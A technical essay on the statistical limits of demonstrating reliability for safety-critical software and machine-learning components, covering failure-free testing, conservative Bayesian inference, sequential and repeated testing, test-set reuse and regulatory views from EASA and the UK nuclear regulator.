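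A failure-free run sets an upper limit on the failure rate but does not estimate the rate itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and two companies had relied on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The approximation does have this weakness, but Kalra and Paddock used it only for cases with more than 30 expected failures, and their figure of 275 million miles does not depend on it.

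### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993, two pairs of researchers examined whether anything could close a gap of hundreds of thousands of years. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies ran at the same time, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

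They then looked at reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as engineers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years, by coincidence the same figure as in the table.

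Redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. If two versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But separate teams can make the same mistake, perhaps because both find the same part of the problem difficult. If one failure in a thousand is common to both versions, the pair fails together about ten times as often. To rule out such a small overlap by experiment, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as a single ultra-reliable program.

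Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly on each input. Testing can then compress years of operation into a short time. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a month would need 16 days of testing to reach the same target. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so they saw no such shortcut for it.

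Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a complementary argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor has no reason before testing to favour one failure rate over another, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). A program that has run for a year without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for a second year without one. After 10,000 failure-free hours, its chance of completing the 75 million hours that a large airliner fleet might fly without a failure is about one in 7,500.

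An assessor who wants to claim more must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development practice, experience with earlier products, diverse versions and mathematical proof, and found none strong enough to make up the missing orders of magnitude. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

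These arguments concern what people can demonstrate before a system enters service. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, and most bugs may never matter, but an authority that approves the program has to rely on something other than a measured failure rate to believe this.

### What carries the rest of the claim

Aviation relies mainly on disciplined development and the design of the aircraft around the software, and DO-178C requires no measured failure rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so a general standard is unlikely to require it. He adds that where quantification is possible, a team that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

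Engineers can also shorten testing by accounting for how often a failure causes harm. Most false braking harms nobody, because a collision happens only if a car is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. If one false braking in ten causes a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is ten times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the required testing falls from six million kilometres to 600,000. The maker then has to defend the one-in-ten figure, which may depend on traffic and on the system itself. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of shortening road tests, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

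The computer scientist John Rushby has proposed a way to connect careful development with a numerical claim. Since software does not wear out, a program with no fault that could cause a dangerous failure will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. The probability of getting through n hours without such a failure is therefore:

P(no failure in n hours) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × P(no failure in n hours, if faulty)

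The first term does not shrink as n grows. If a fleet flies 75 million hours over its whole life, a failure rate of one in a billion hours gives a 93 per cent chance of no failure. Assessors who are 93 per cent sure that the software is fault-free can claim the same chance without measuring a failure rate. That is an ordinary degree of confidence, and the record of similar software can support or undermine it.

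The argument does not cover the other 7 per cent. The formula puts no limit on how soon faulty software might fail, so it could fail in its first week. Failure-free test flights and early service help because they gradually rule out faults that would cause early failures.

Rushby and Littlewood later applied the idea to systems with two channels, one complex and one simple. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is risky because the same difficult situation may cause both to fail. But whether the simple channel contains any fault does not depend on which situation arises. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that both numbers are known. An assessor who is unsure of both must consider whether one mistaken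 belief could make both wrong.

Very little of this applies to the trained component itself. A network that gets 2 per cent of its test images wrong is not fault-free. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a British safety consultancy for the UK nuclear regulator, describes removing every error from such a component as effectively impossible. Retraining to correct one error changes the behaviour on all other inputs and is likely to introduce new errors. What counts as a fault is also open to dispute when nobody can write down the correct output for every input.

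The argument can still apply to the conventional code that runs the network and to a simple, fully specified backup. For the network itself, an assessor could at most replace "free of faults" with "very unlikely to fail" and then work out what that belief adds to the evidence from testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates this description, called the prior, with the test results. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the shape of the prior, and few people can justify a complete prior.

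Conservative Bayesian inference requires less failure-free testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem of showing that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers.

The assessor begins with a goal and a degree of confidence that the design meets it. Zhao and colleagues took a goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers, and 90 per cent confidence. Infinitely many priors fit both the goal and the confidence, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

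When the test produces no deaths, the worst prior has only two points. It places 90 per cent of the probability exactly at the goal, since any lower rate would make the car safer, and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. A car barely over that rate could easily finish the test without a death, whereas a far more dangerous car would soon cause one.

Finally, the assessor applies Bayes' theorem to the two possibilities. With prior confidence θ, goal ε, claimed limit p and n miles without a death:

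Confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With these numbers, confidence that the car meets the goal reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles without a death. A car that met the goal would almost certainly drive that far without a death, so its share of the probability stays at about 0.89. A car at the human rate would have a 0.47 probability of doing so, which reduces its share from 0.10 to 0.047. The two shares now total 0.94, and dividing 0.89 by that total gives 0.95.

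The test is a quarter as long as RAND's because it relies heavily on prior evidence. If that evidence is wrong, the test may not reveal the error. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47 per cent chance of passing, and one twice as dangerous has a 22 per cent chance. An assessor who should have started at 10 per cent confidence should be only 19 per cent confident after the same 69 million miles. That assessor would need 476 million miles to reach 95 per cent, more than RAND's 275 million.

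A single death also greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula gives about 186 million miles if nobody dies. With one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. The method has to allow for the possibility that the 90 per cent confidence applies to a car with an almost immeasurably low death rate, and one death makes such a low rate very hard to believe.

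The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the original goal. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than humans cannot use it to conclude, from any number of failure-free miles, that the car is a thousand times safer. Assessors also cannot reuse the worst-case prior from one calculation in another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit does not give the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them makes the result too optimistic.

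In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of Zhao's co-authors defended the approach as more realistic than RAND's, arguing that nobody would develop a car without many precautions. Those precautions are a good reason to use prior evidence, but they do not automatically justify 90 per cent confidence. For a car that relies on trained components, Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence could come from simpler safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Without such subsystems, it is hard to see what would justify such high confidence.

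### Reactor protection, where the numbers are within reach

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. It may go months or years without a real demand, so it resembles the slow systems that Butler and Finelli exempted. Engineers can simulate random emergencies, feed the resulting sensor signals to the software and check that it responds correctly.

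Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, as their example. Its primary protection system uses software, and its secondary system is made of hardwired circuits. The targets were no more than one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary.

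The zero-failure formula requires about 4,600 tests for the primary target and about 46,000 for the secondary target, both at 99 per cent confidence. The engineers at Sizewell may have run a different number. If each simulated emergency lasted a minute, 46,000 tests would take 32 days. A company could feasibly run that many, and could repeat the whole series if it had to change the software.

If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on only one in ten million demands. Testing that figure directly at 99 per cent confidence would take 46 million simulated emergencies, or about 88 years. The design therefore has to support the part of the claim that testing cannot. Using different technologies in the two systems makes a shared mistake less likely, though both could still be flawed if the engineers misunderstood how the reactor behaves.

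The British nuclear industry justifies computer-based safety systems with two separate lines of evidence, which Adelard calls legs, rather than with these tests alone. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage. The second consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which other people examine the finished system, and can include statistical testing. Neither leg has to prove the whole claim, and each may reveal weaknesses in the other.

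### When the tests are not independent

The formula assumes that tests are independent. If the software keeps internal state between tests, or if similar inputs arrive in clusters, a thousand successes may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent successes would.

Salako and Zhao show that in the most extreme case, where every outcome repeats the first, tests after the first add no evidence. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing the first test, and the same chance of passing a million.

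Few assessors would believe anything so extreme, but Salako and Zhao also considered assessors who saw only a 5 per cent chance that successes tended to follow successes. As failure-free tests accumulated, the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. After a long enough run, the best explanation for the lack of failures may be that the tests were too easy or the checking program missed failures.

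This is a worst-case result. Testers can remove much of the doubt about independence by resetting the software before every test and drawing each emergency at random. Independence is also a reasonable assumption when real demands are rare and the system returns to the same state between them. Salako and Zhao add that, in preliminary results, the problem is much smaller when the assessor has some justified belief that the software contains no faults. An assessor can justify that belief for a simple protection system, but hardly for a neural network.

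Many frozen models are easy to reset because they keep nothing from one input to the next. Getting independent inputs is harder. Low sun can spoil a long run of camera frames, so testers should count each whole approach, not each frame, as one test. Similarly, a million miles driven in one city during one summer contain far fewer independent challenges than a million miles drawn at random from the whole country and year.

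### When the operational profile is wrong

A component's failure rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose the camera misses one obstacle in 100 when the sun is low and never misses one otherwise. If low sun occurs in one test approach in 1,000, the overall failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, and the component has a 97 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. An airline then uses the same camera on a west-facing runway where a fifth of the landings are towards the setting sun. The failure rate there is one in 500, twice the limit that the tests were meant to establish.

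Engineers can allow for some of this error in advance. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The component must not miss more than two signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. If the test conditions matched real use perfectly, the developers could show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit by testing it on 100,000 images and finding fewer than 149 misses.

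A component can end up outside its operating domain when a car crosses into France or authorities redesign signs. If experts estimate that this will happen in one use in 2,000, Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every such use is a failure. The permitted failure rate inside the domain then falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. The correction is small because the target is modest. Under this assumption, a target of one failure in a billion uses could not be met if more than one use in a billion fell outside the domain, however well the component performed inside it.

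Testers can also test rare conditions more often than they occur in use, then correct for the difference. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of this general kind for trained classifiers. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the model errs within each cell, and weights the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. If the profile of use changes, engineers can recalculate the total without repeating every test. They still need to know the new profile, and estimating one for camera images is a research problem because the images have so many dimensions. Dong and colleagues described profile-based testing of trained components as still in its infancy.

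Testing on a held-back part of a data set cannot show how a component performs in conditions missing from the whole set. If all the images came from sunny airports, the test images will be as unrepresentative of foggy airports as the training images.

### What the UK nuclear regulator's work says about trained components

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard to find out how far existing practice could accommodate machine learning. Adelard reported in March 2026 that a trained component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The usual safety case rests on production excellence and independent assessment, and both are weaker for a trained component. Production excellence depends on practices that prevent and remove faults, and developers of trained components have few settled ones. Independent assessors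 can analyse the conventional code, but they can do little with the trained model except test it from outside.

Adelard is sceptical about what those tests can achieve. Engineers usually test conventional software at boundary values, such as just above and just below a temperature limit, and infer that it behaves predictably in between. A trained model may have no clear boundaries, or may fail far from them. Testing would then have to cover almost every possible input, which is impossible.

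This objection defeats a claim that the component never fails, but it is weaker against a claim of a modest failure rate. The zero-failure formula does not depend on how the component behaves between the tested inputs. Three thousand random demands without a failure support a claimed failure rate of at most one in 1,000, whether the component is a neural network or a set of relays, provided the profile is right and the tests are independent.

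For a trained component, those provisos are difficult to meet, and the test itself is difficult to pass. Many models make errors too often to pass 3,000 tests in a row. People usually have to label each test input or judge each output, which Adelard considers impractical at scale. A simulator can produce 46,000 emergencies with known correct responses far more cheaply than a team can label 46,000 inspection images, but Adelard warns that simulated data always simplify to some extent, and that a model may be sensitive to those simplifications in ways nobody understands.

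Adelard does not rule out trained components in nuclear installations. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a component that sometimes fails could still reduce the overall risk, for example by sparing workers a task that exposes them to radiation. The safety argument would then have to show that the rest of the system can tolerate the component's failures or detect them and recover in time.

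A pilot that ONR ran with the Environment Agency in 2023 also found that substantiating the reliability of AI systems was difficult and that operators should introduce them in phases. In May, ONR (2026) published the findings of a larger exercise with more than 20 participants from ten organisations, including the operators of Sellafield and the developers of Hinkley Point C. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* states that these findings are not a formal regulatory position, so an operator who wants to use a trained component still has to justify it case by case.

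## What happens to the evidence if testing stops early or the model changes?

The zero-failure formula works only if the testers fix the length of the test in advance and the component stays the same throughout. Few projects meet both conditions, because managers want results before the test is over and engineers repair the faults it reveals. Stopping early or changing the component can raise the chance of accepting a bad component from 5 per cent to a much higher figure, even if everyone reports every result honestly.

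### Looking at the results early

Suppose a team retrains the runway camera's model and the error rate stays the same. The team does not know this, so it tests both models on 5,000 new images. It will report a difference if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If it analyses the results once, at the end, it has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. If it analyses them after every 1,000 images and stops at the first difference that meets this threshold, that chance rises to about 14 per cent.

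| Equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of a false announcement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

The measured gap between two equally good models varies by chance, and a team that checks it repeatedly will tend to stop when it happens to be large. Five independent checks would give a 23 per cent chance of falsely announcing a difference. The true chance is lower because each check includes the data from earlier ones. With no limit on the number of checks, the team is certain to announce a false difference eventually.

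In a failure-free test, looking at the results early changes nothing if the component can pass only at the 3,000th test and any failure ends the attempt. A team that runs out of money after 1,000 tests without a failure can still claim with 95 per cent confidence that the component fails no more than about once in 330 demands. Its confidence in the original limit of one in 1,000 would be only 63 per cent.

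Medical researchers have a good reason to look early, since patients should not stay on the worse treatment for longer than necessary. They use group sequential designs, which fix a small number of looks in advance and make each one stricter. Stuart Pocock's design applies the same threshold every time. The design by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming requires overwhelming evidence at first and nearly ordinary evidence at the end. At look k of K, it stops the trial if the difference, divided by its standard error, exceeds

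C × √(K/k)

For five looks and an overall error of 5 per cent, C is 2.04.

| Look | Error level, Pocock | Error level, O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

These thresholds rely on the bell-curve approximation, so they work for error rates of a few per cent measured on thousands of images, but not for tests where only one or two failures are expected.

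### Tests that can stop after any result

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for inspecting military supplies in the Second World War, allows a look after every single result. The testers first choose a failure rate that would be good and one that would be bad. After each result they calculate

L = P(results so far, if bad) / P(results so far, if good)

Suppose α is the acceptable chance of passing a bad component and β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one. Testers accept the component when L falls to α / (1 − β), reject it when L rises to (1 − α) / β, and continue testing while L is between the two limits.

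Take a camera model that would be good with errors on 1 per cent of images and bad with errors on 5 per cent. With α and β both at 5 per cent, the limits are 1/19 and 19. Every error multiplies L by 0.05/0.01, or 5. Every correct answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Here are two possible runs:

| Run | Image | Result | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | First error | 2.3 |
| First | 112 | Still only one error | 0.051, so accept |
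| Second | 12 | First error | 3.2 |
| Second | 25 | Second error | 9.7 |
| Second | 40 | Third error | 27, so reject |

A model with no errors would pass the sequential test after 72 images. A conventional test with similar error rates would use 181 images and allow four errors. The sequential test needs about 107 images on average for a good model and 64 for a bad one, by Wald's approximations. But it has no maximum length, so a team with a deadline has to set one and decide beforehand what verdict to give if time runs out.

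A one-sided version can only reject, which suits a component that stays in use during the checks. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) analysed it in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* for a learner that has to find and discard unsafe actions. This version rejects a model once L reaches 1/α. For the camera model, that happens when the number of errors reaches 1.8 plus one for every 40 images. A good model then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being rejected, however long the checks continue, and a bad one is certain to be rejected eventually. The 5 per cent limit holds because the average value of L for a model at the good rate stays at 1, so no more than one such model in 20 can ever reach the threshold of 20.

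The same reasoning produces a confidence sequence, a series of confidence limits that all hold at once with the stated probability. Testers can look whenever they like, stop for any reason and still quote the latest limits. One simple version compares each possible failure rate p with the average over all possible rates. After n tests with k failures, it rules out p if

∫₀¹ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dq ≥ (1/α) × p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

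This freedom can require more tests. The table gives the number of tests needed to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands, with a 5 per cent chance of error. For the sequential test, a rate of one in 10,000 counts as good.

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed failure-free test | 3,000 | Rejected |
| Wald's sequential test | 3,270 | 5,830 |
| Confidence sequence above | 12,400 | 15,400 |

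The confidence sequence requires many tests because it averages over every failure rate from zero to one. If it averages only over rates below the claimed limit, about 4,500 failure-free tests are enough.

No method can accept a component after fewer than 3,000 tests. If a rule required only 2,000 flawless tests, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 14 per cent chance of passing. Sequential testing can therefore reject bad components sooner and give good ones a second chance after a failure, but it cannot shorten the test for a component that never fails.

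### Trying again after a failure

When a safety-critical component fails its test, engineers usually fix the fault and run the test again from the beginning. This seems cautious because the component's earlier successes no longer count.

Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 demands and the fixes don't lower that rate. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With enough attempts, it is almost certain to pass. The danger is greatest for components near the limit. One that fails twice as often has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts.

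In discussions about the software-based protection system of a nuclear reactor, the utility had volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, as a demonstration separate from the licensing process. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked what the regulator should require if one of those demands failed. They proposed keeping every earlier result, including the failure, and assuming that the repair made no difference. Their two stopping rules both start from the belief that all failure rates are equally plausible.

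Under the first rule, testing ends when the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. After j failures in N tests, the plausibility of a failure rate p is proportional to p^j (1 − p)^(N−j), and N must be large enough that 99 per cent of the total plausibility lies below p = 0.001.

The second rule is about future behaviour. Testing ends when the probability of getting through a chosen period s without a failure is high enough. For a system that runs continuously and has failed j times in t hours, that probability is

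P(no failure in the next s hours) = [t / (t + s)]^(j+1)

The version for separate demands gives almost the same numbers. Littlewood and Wright chose a target of about 99 per cent for the next 46 demands so that both rules would begin with the same test.

| Failures so far | Total tests, failure-rate rule | Total tests, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
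| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the failure-rate rule requires another 5,635 tests, more than the original number. If it comes on the last demand, the rule requires only 2,033 more. The prediction rule always makes the next test longer than the previous one, even after a failure on the last demand, when it requires 4,627 more tests. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for this reason, and because a user cares more about whether the system will work than about a limit on its failure rate.

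The prediction rule also makes it less likely that an inadequate component will pass after repeated tests. A component that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing the first test under either rule. If no repair ever helps, its chance of passing by the fourth test is about 2.4 per cent under the failure-rate rule, and it will eventually pass if testing continues indefinitely. Under the prediction rule, its chance of ever passing is about 1.05 per cent. The failure-rate rule applies the same 99 per cent standard to every test, so it has the same weakness as repeatedly checking results at the 5 per cent significance level.

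The order of the tests also matters. In the reactor case, the testers ran the demands in batches for convenience, with all the pipe breaks of one kind together. They then had to finish every batch before they could apply either rule, because the first failure in the sorted list would not necessarily come first in a random order.

### What the conservative rules leave out

The number of tests required depends heavily on the assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) replaces this assumption with much weaker statements. In one case, the assessor gives only the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher than one in 10,000. These probabilities agree with the original assumption, but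 the calculation uses the worst case that fits them. The target of 46 demands then requires 46,861 tests with no failures, ten times as many as before, or 52,320 with one failure.

Under some sets of beliefs, no amount of later success can make up for a failure. In this example, that would happen if the middle range extended to one failure in 4,000 demands. A single failure would rule out a perfect component, and the assessor's stated beliefs would leave open the possibility that all the remaining good candidates are slightly too unreliable to meet the target. An assessor who wants to allow for a failure therefore has to justify more detailed beliefs before the test begins.

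A larger gap is that Littlewood and Wright's rules make no allowance for a repair that introduces a new fault, though they admit that such a fault could be of any size. The rules also give no credit for removing the old fault, since it may have contributed very little to the failure rate. Engineers can at least inspect the few lines that changed in hand-written code, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the assumption that the failure rate stayed the same is hard to defend.

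A simpler method avoids the assumption by dividing the permitted error among the attempts. The first attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a component at the limit, the second has 1.25 per cent, and the chance keeps halving, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, the first test needs about 3,690 failure-free demands, the second 4,380 and the third 5,080. Each version must pass on its own record with fresh random demands, so the 5 per cent limit holds whether the repairs helped, did nothing or made the component worse. The method's weakness is that it treats early and late failures alike, although three quick failures ought to make a regulator doubt the developers. It still seems the safer choice for a retrained model.

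### Stopping because the component cannot pass

If the results are so poor that continuing would waste time, the team can stop testing and reject the component. It can do this at any point, provided that it records a failure and does not quietly start again. Stopping early to reject a component never makes it easier for a bad one to pass, because it only turns possible passes into failures.

The difficulty is judging when a model has almost no chance of passing. Suppose a model makes three errors in the first 60 images of the 181-image test, which allows four. It can make only one more in the remaining 121. Its chance of passing is 1.5 per cent if its true error rate is the 5 per cent observed so far, but 66 per cent if the true rate is the 1 per cent its developers hoped for. A team should therefore decide in advance which error rate to assume and what chance of passing is too small to continue.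 A cautious rule would stop the test only when even a good model would probably fail.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats the decision of how much to test as a planning problem for a manufacturer of automated vehicles. Every quarter, the manufacturer looks at the number of hazardous events so far and chooses how many tests to run next. It earns a reward when it reaches a set level of confidence, such as 95 per cent, that the event rate is below the limit, and it incurs a penalty for each event. The method works backwards from the last quarter to find the best choice for every possible test record.

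If the manufacturer has only one quarter left and its record is already worse than the limit, further testing is rarely worthwhile. At 95 per cent confidence, it makes sense only if the manufacturer values success at least 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event. At 99 per cent, the ratio is about 25,000. No manufacturer should value a release that highly if the events are deaths. With several quarters left, a few more tests can make sense if the record is still short, if the engineers expect to improve the vehicle, or if strong earlier evidence suggests that the bad results were unlucky.

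These policies aim to maximise the manufacturer's return from testing, which is a different aim from protecting the public against a system that passes by chance. The manufacturer checks the same 95 per cent criterion every quarter, so the problem of repeated looks arises again. Morton and colleagues note that the prediction rule could replace that criterion, and a regulator would have good reason to insist on it.

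### When the test set wears out

Engineers can also try again by retraining the component. They often test successive versions on the same stored images, because collecting and labelling new ones is expensive. EASA's *Concept Paper* warns that changing the data or the training after a model performs poorly in verification "may invalidate the test data set".

The test images are unchanged, but the engineers now know which kinds the model gets wrong. If the score was poor and most of the errors came from wet runways, they will add wet runways to the training data. The model may then improve on wet runways in general, or on few beyond those in the test set, and the engineers can no longer use the same test set to tell which.

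Information leaks even if the engineers see only the total score. If they choose the best of 1,000 models, all fixed before the first test on 10,000 images, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points:

ε = √{ ln(1,000/δ) / (2n) }

The problem is much worse when each score influences the next model. In an extreme example, a coin flip decides the correct answer for each of 10,000 images, so no model can do better than 50 per cent on new ones. An engineer scores 1,000 models that guess at random, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50 per cent, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model will score about 60 per cent on the test set because it fits chance patterns in the test answers, even though the engineer saw only the scores and never the answers themselves.

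Ordinary development is less extreme than this. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for well-known image-recognition benchmarks in 2019, the models' accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on the largest benchmark. But the models that had done best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones, and the researchers attributed the drop more to slightly harder images than to years of reusing the old test sets. These results are more reassuring for ranking models than for certification, which depends on the absolute error rate.

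In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the reusable holdout. A program keeps the test set hidden from engineers and compares each model's score on it with the model's score on the training data. If the two scores are close, the program reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test score with random noise added. Engineers can check a great many models this way, but the test set is used up after a limited number of checks expose a difference.

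The method protects against misleading feedback but doesn't address gaps in the data. The noise would also hide a failure rate of one in 100,000. The protection ends as soon as an engineer opens the failed images to find out what went wrong, which is often the most useful thing to do after a failure.

For a final verdict, sealing several test sets at the start and using each only once is safer. Five sets of 10,000 images, each tested at the 1 per cent level, keep the overall error below 5 per cent. The margin of error on each result rises only from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The drawback is having to collect 50,000 images and leave most of them untouched.

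### How much an old version's record is worth

A manufacturer that improves its model every few months may never finish a long test before the next version is ready, so it would like to count the old version's experience toward the new one. Engineers have long done this for mechanical equipment, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues point out in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that it is harder with software.

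EASA lists which objectives apply again after different kinds of change. If an applicant moves an approved model to a new computer, the training evidence remains valid, but the applicant must repeat the checks on the installed version. If the model will be used at a new airport, the applicant must also repeat the work on the data and most of the work on training and verification. The final checks that verification is complete apply after every change. The list shows which records an applicant may reuse, but EASA does not specify how many failure-free hours carry over.

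Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, experience in service counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system dramatically less reliable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much the old version's record supports the new version if the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse.

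One of their examples concerns an automated car that moves from one city to another, and the same mathematics applies to a new version in the same city. The aim is to be 95 per cent confident that the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles. The assessor is already 90 per cent confident that each version meets a goal a hundred times stricter, and 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Their formula gives these results:

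| Miles without a death, old version | Miles without a death still needed, new version |
|---|---|
| Old record not used | 75 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.6 billion | 87 million |

The first two rows make sense, but the last looks absurd because a longer perfect record makes the task harder. This happens because the assessor has not said which cases the remaining 5 per cent of doubt covers. In the worst case, it covers exactly those in which the old car was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. Each further mile the old car drives without failure makes it more likely that it was almost perfect, and so gives that case more weight.

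A stronger belief removes the paradox. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate. They call this unconditional improvement. If the old version has an almost unlimited record without failures, the lowest confidence that the new version meets the limit p after n failure-free tests of its own is

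Confidence = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the stricter goal. Before the new version has run any tests, n is zero and the confidence equals φ. The old record can therefore never take the assessor beyond the probability that the change did no harm. With φ at 95 per cent and the same figures for the car, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident on the first day. Reaching 99 per cent would take another 167 million miles, compared with 242 million if the old record did not count.

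The result then depends heavily on φ. A high value is reasonable if the change adds an independent safety device that can only stop the car, because the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also suggest the case of a design change that a formal analysis has found to be safer, where φ would be estimated from how often such analyses have turned out to be wrong.

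Retraining can introduce new errors while correcting old ones, so it fits neither description. A developer could try to estimate φ from its own history by counting the earlier updates that made the model worse. That works for common errors, which a test set can measure. For failures that occur once in 100 million miles, the developer cannot tell which updates did harm because it cannot test each version for enough miles, which is also why it needed the old version's record.

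Experience with the old version can also increase the amount of testing the new version needs. Morton and colleagues found that when related experience suggests an event rate above the limit, the new system should always be tested more than one with no history. Even a past rate 10 per cent below the limit can increase the testing required if the assessor is only moderately sure that it applies to the new system, because the true rate could then easily be above the limit. A manufacturer that wants credit for favourable results should expect the regulator to ask for the unfavourable ones too.

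## Can coverage of operating conditions show that testing is complete?

A long failure-free test can leave out whole kinds of conditions. If heavy rain at night occurs on five landings in 10,000, a test of 3,000 random landings has a 22 per cent chance of including none. To avoid such gaps, engineers can list the conditions in which a component must work and count how many the tests include. EASA relies on such counts when it asks applicants to confirm that verification is complete. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide for developers of autonomous systems, also makes coverage of the defined operating scenarios a criterion for test data.

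### Turning an operating domain into a list

Engineers make an operating domain countable by describing it with parameters such as rainfall and brightness. They give each parameter a range, divide the range into bins, and remove combinations that cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 35 degrees.

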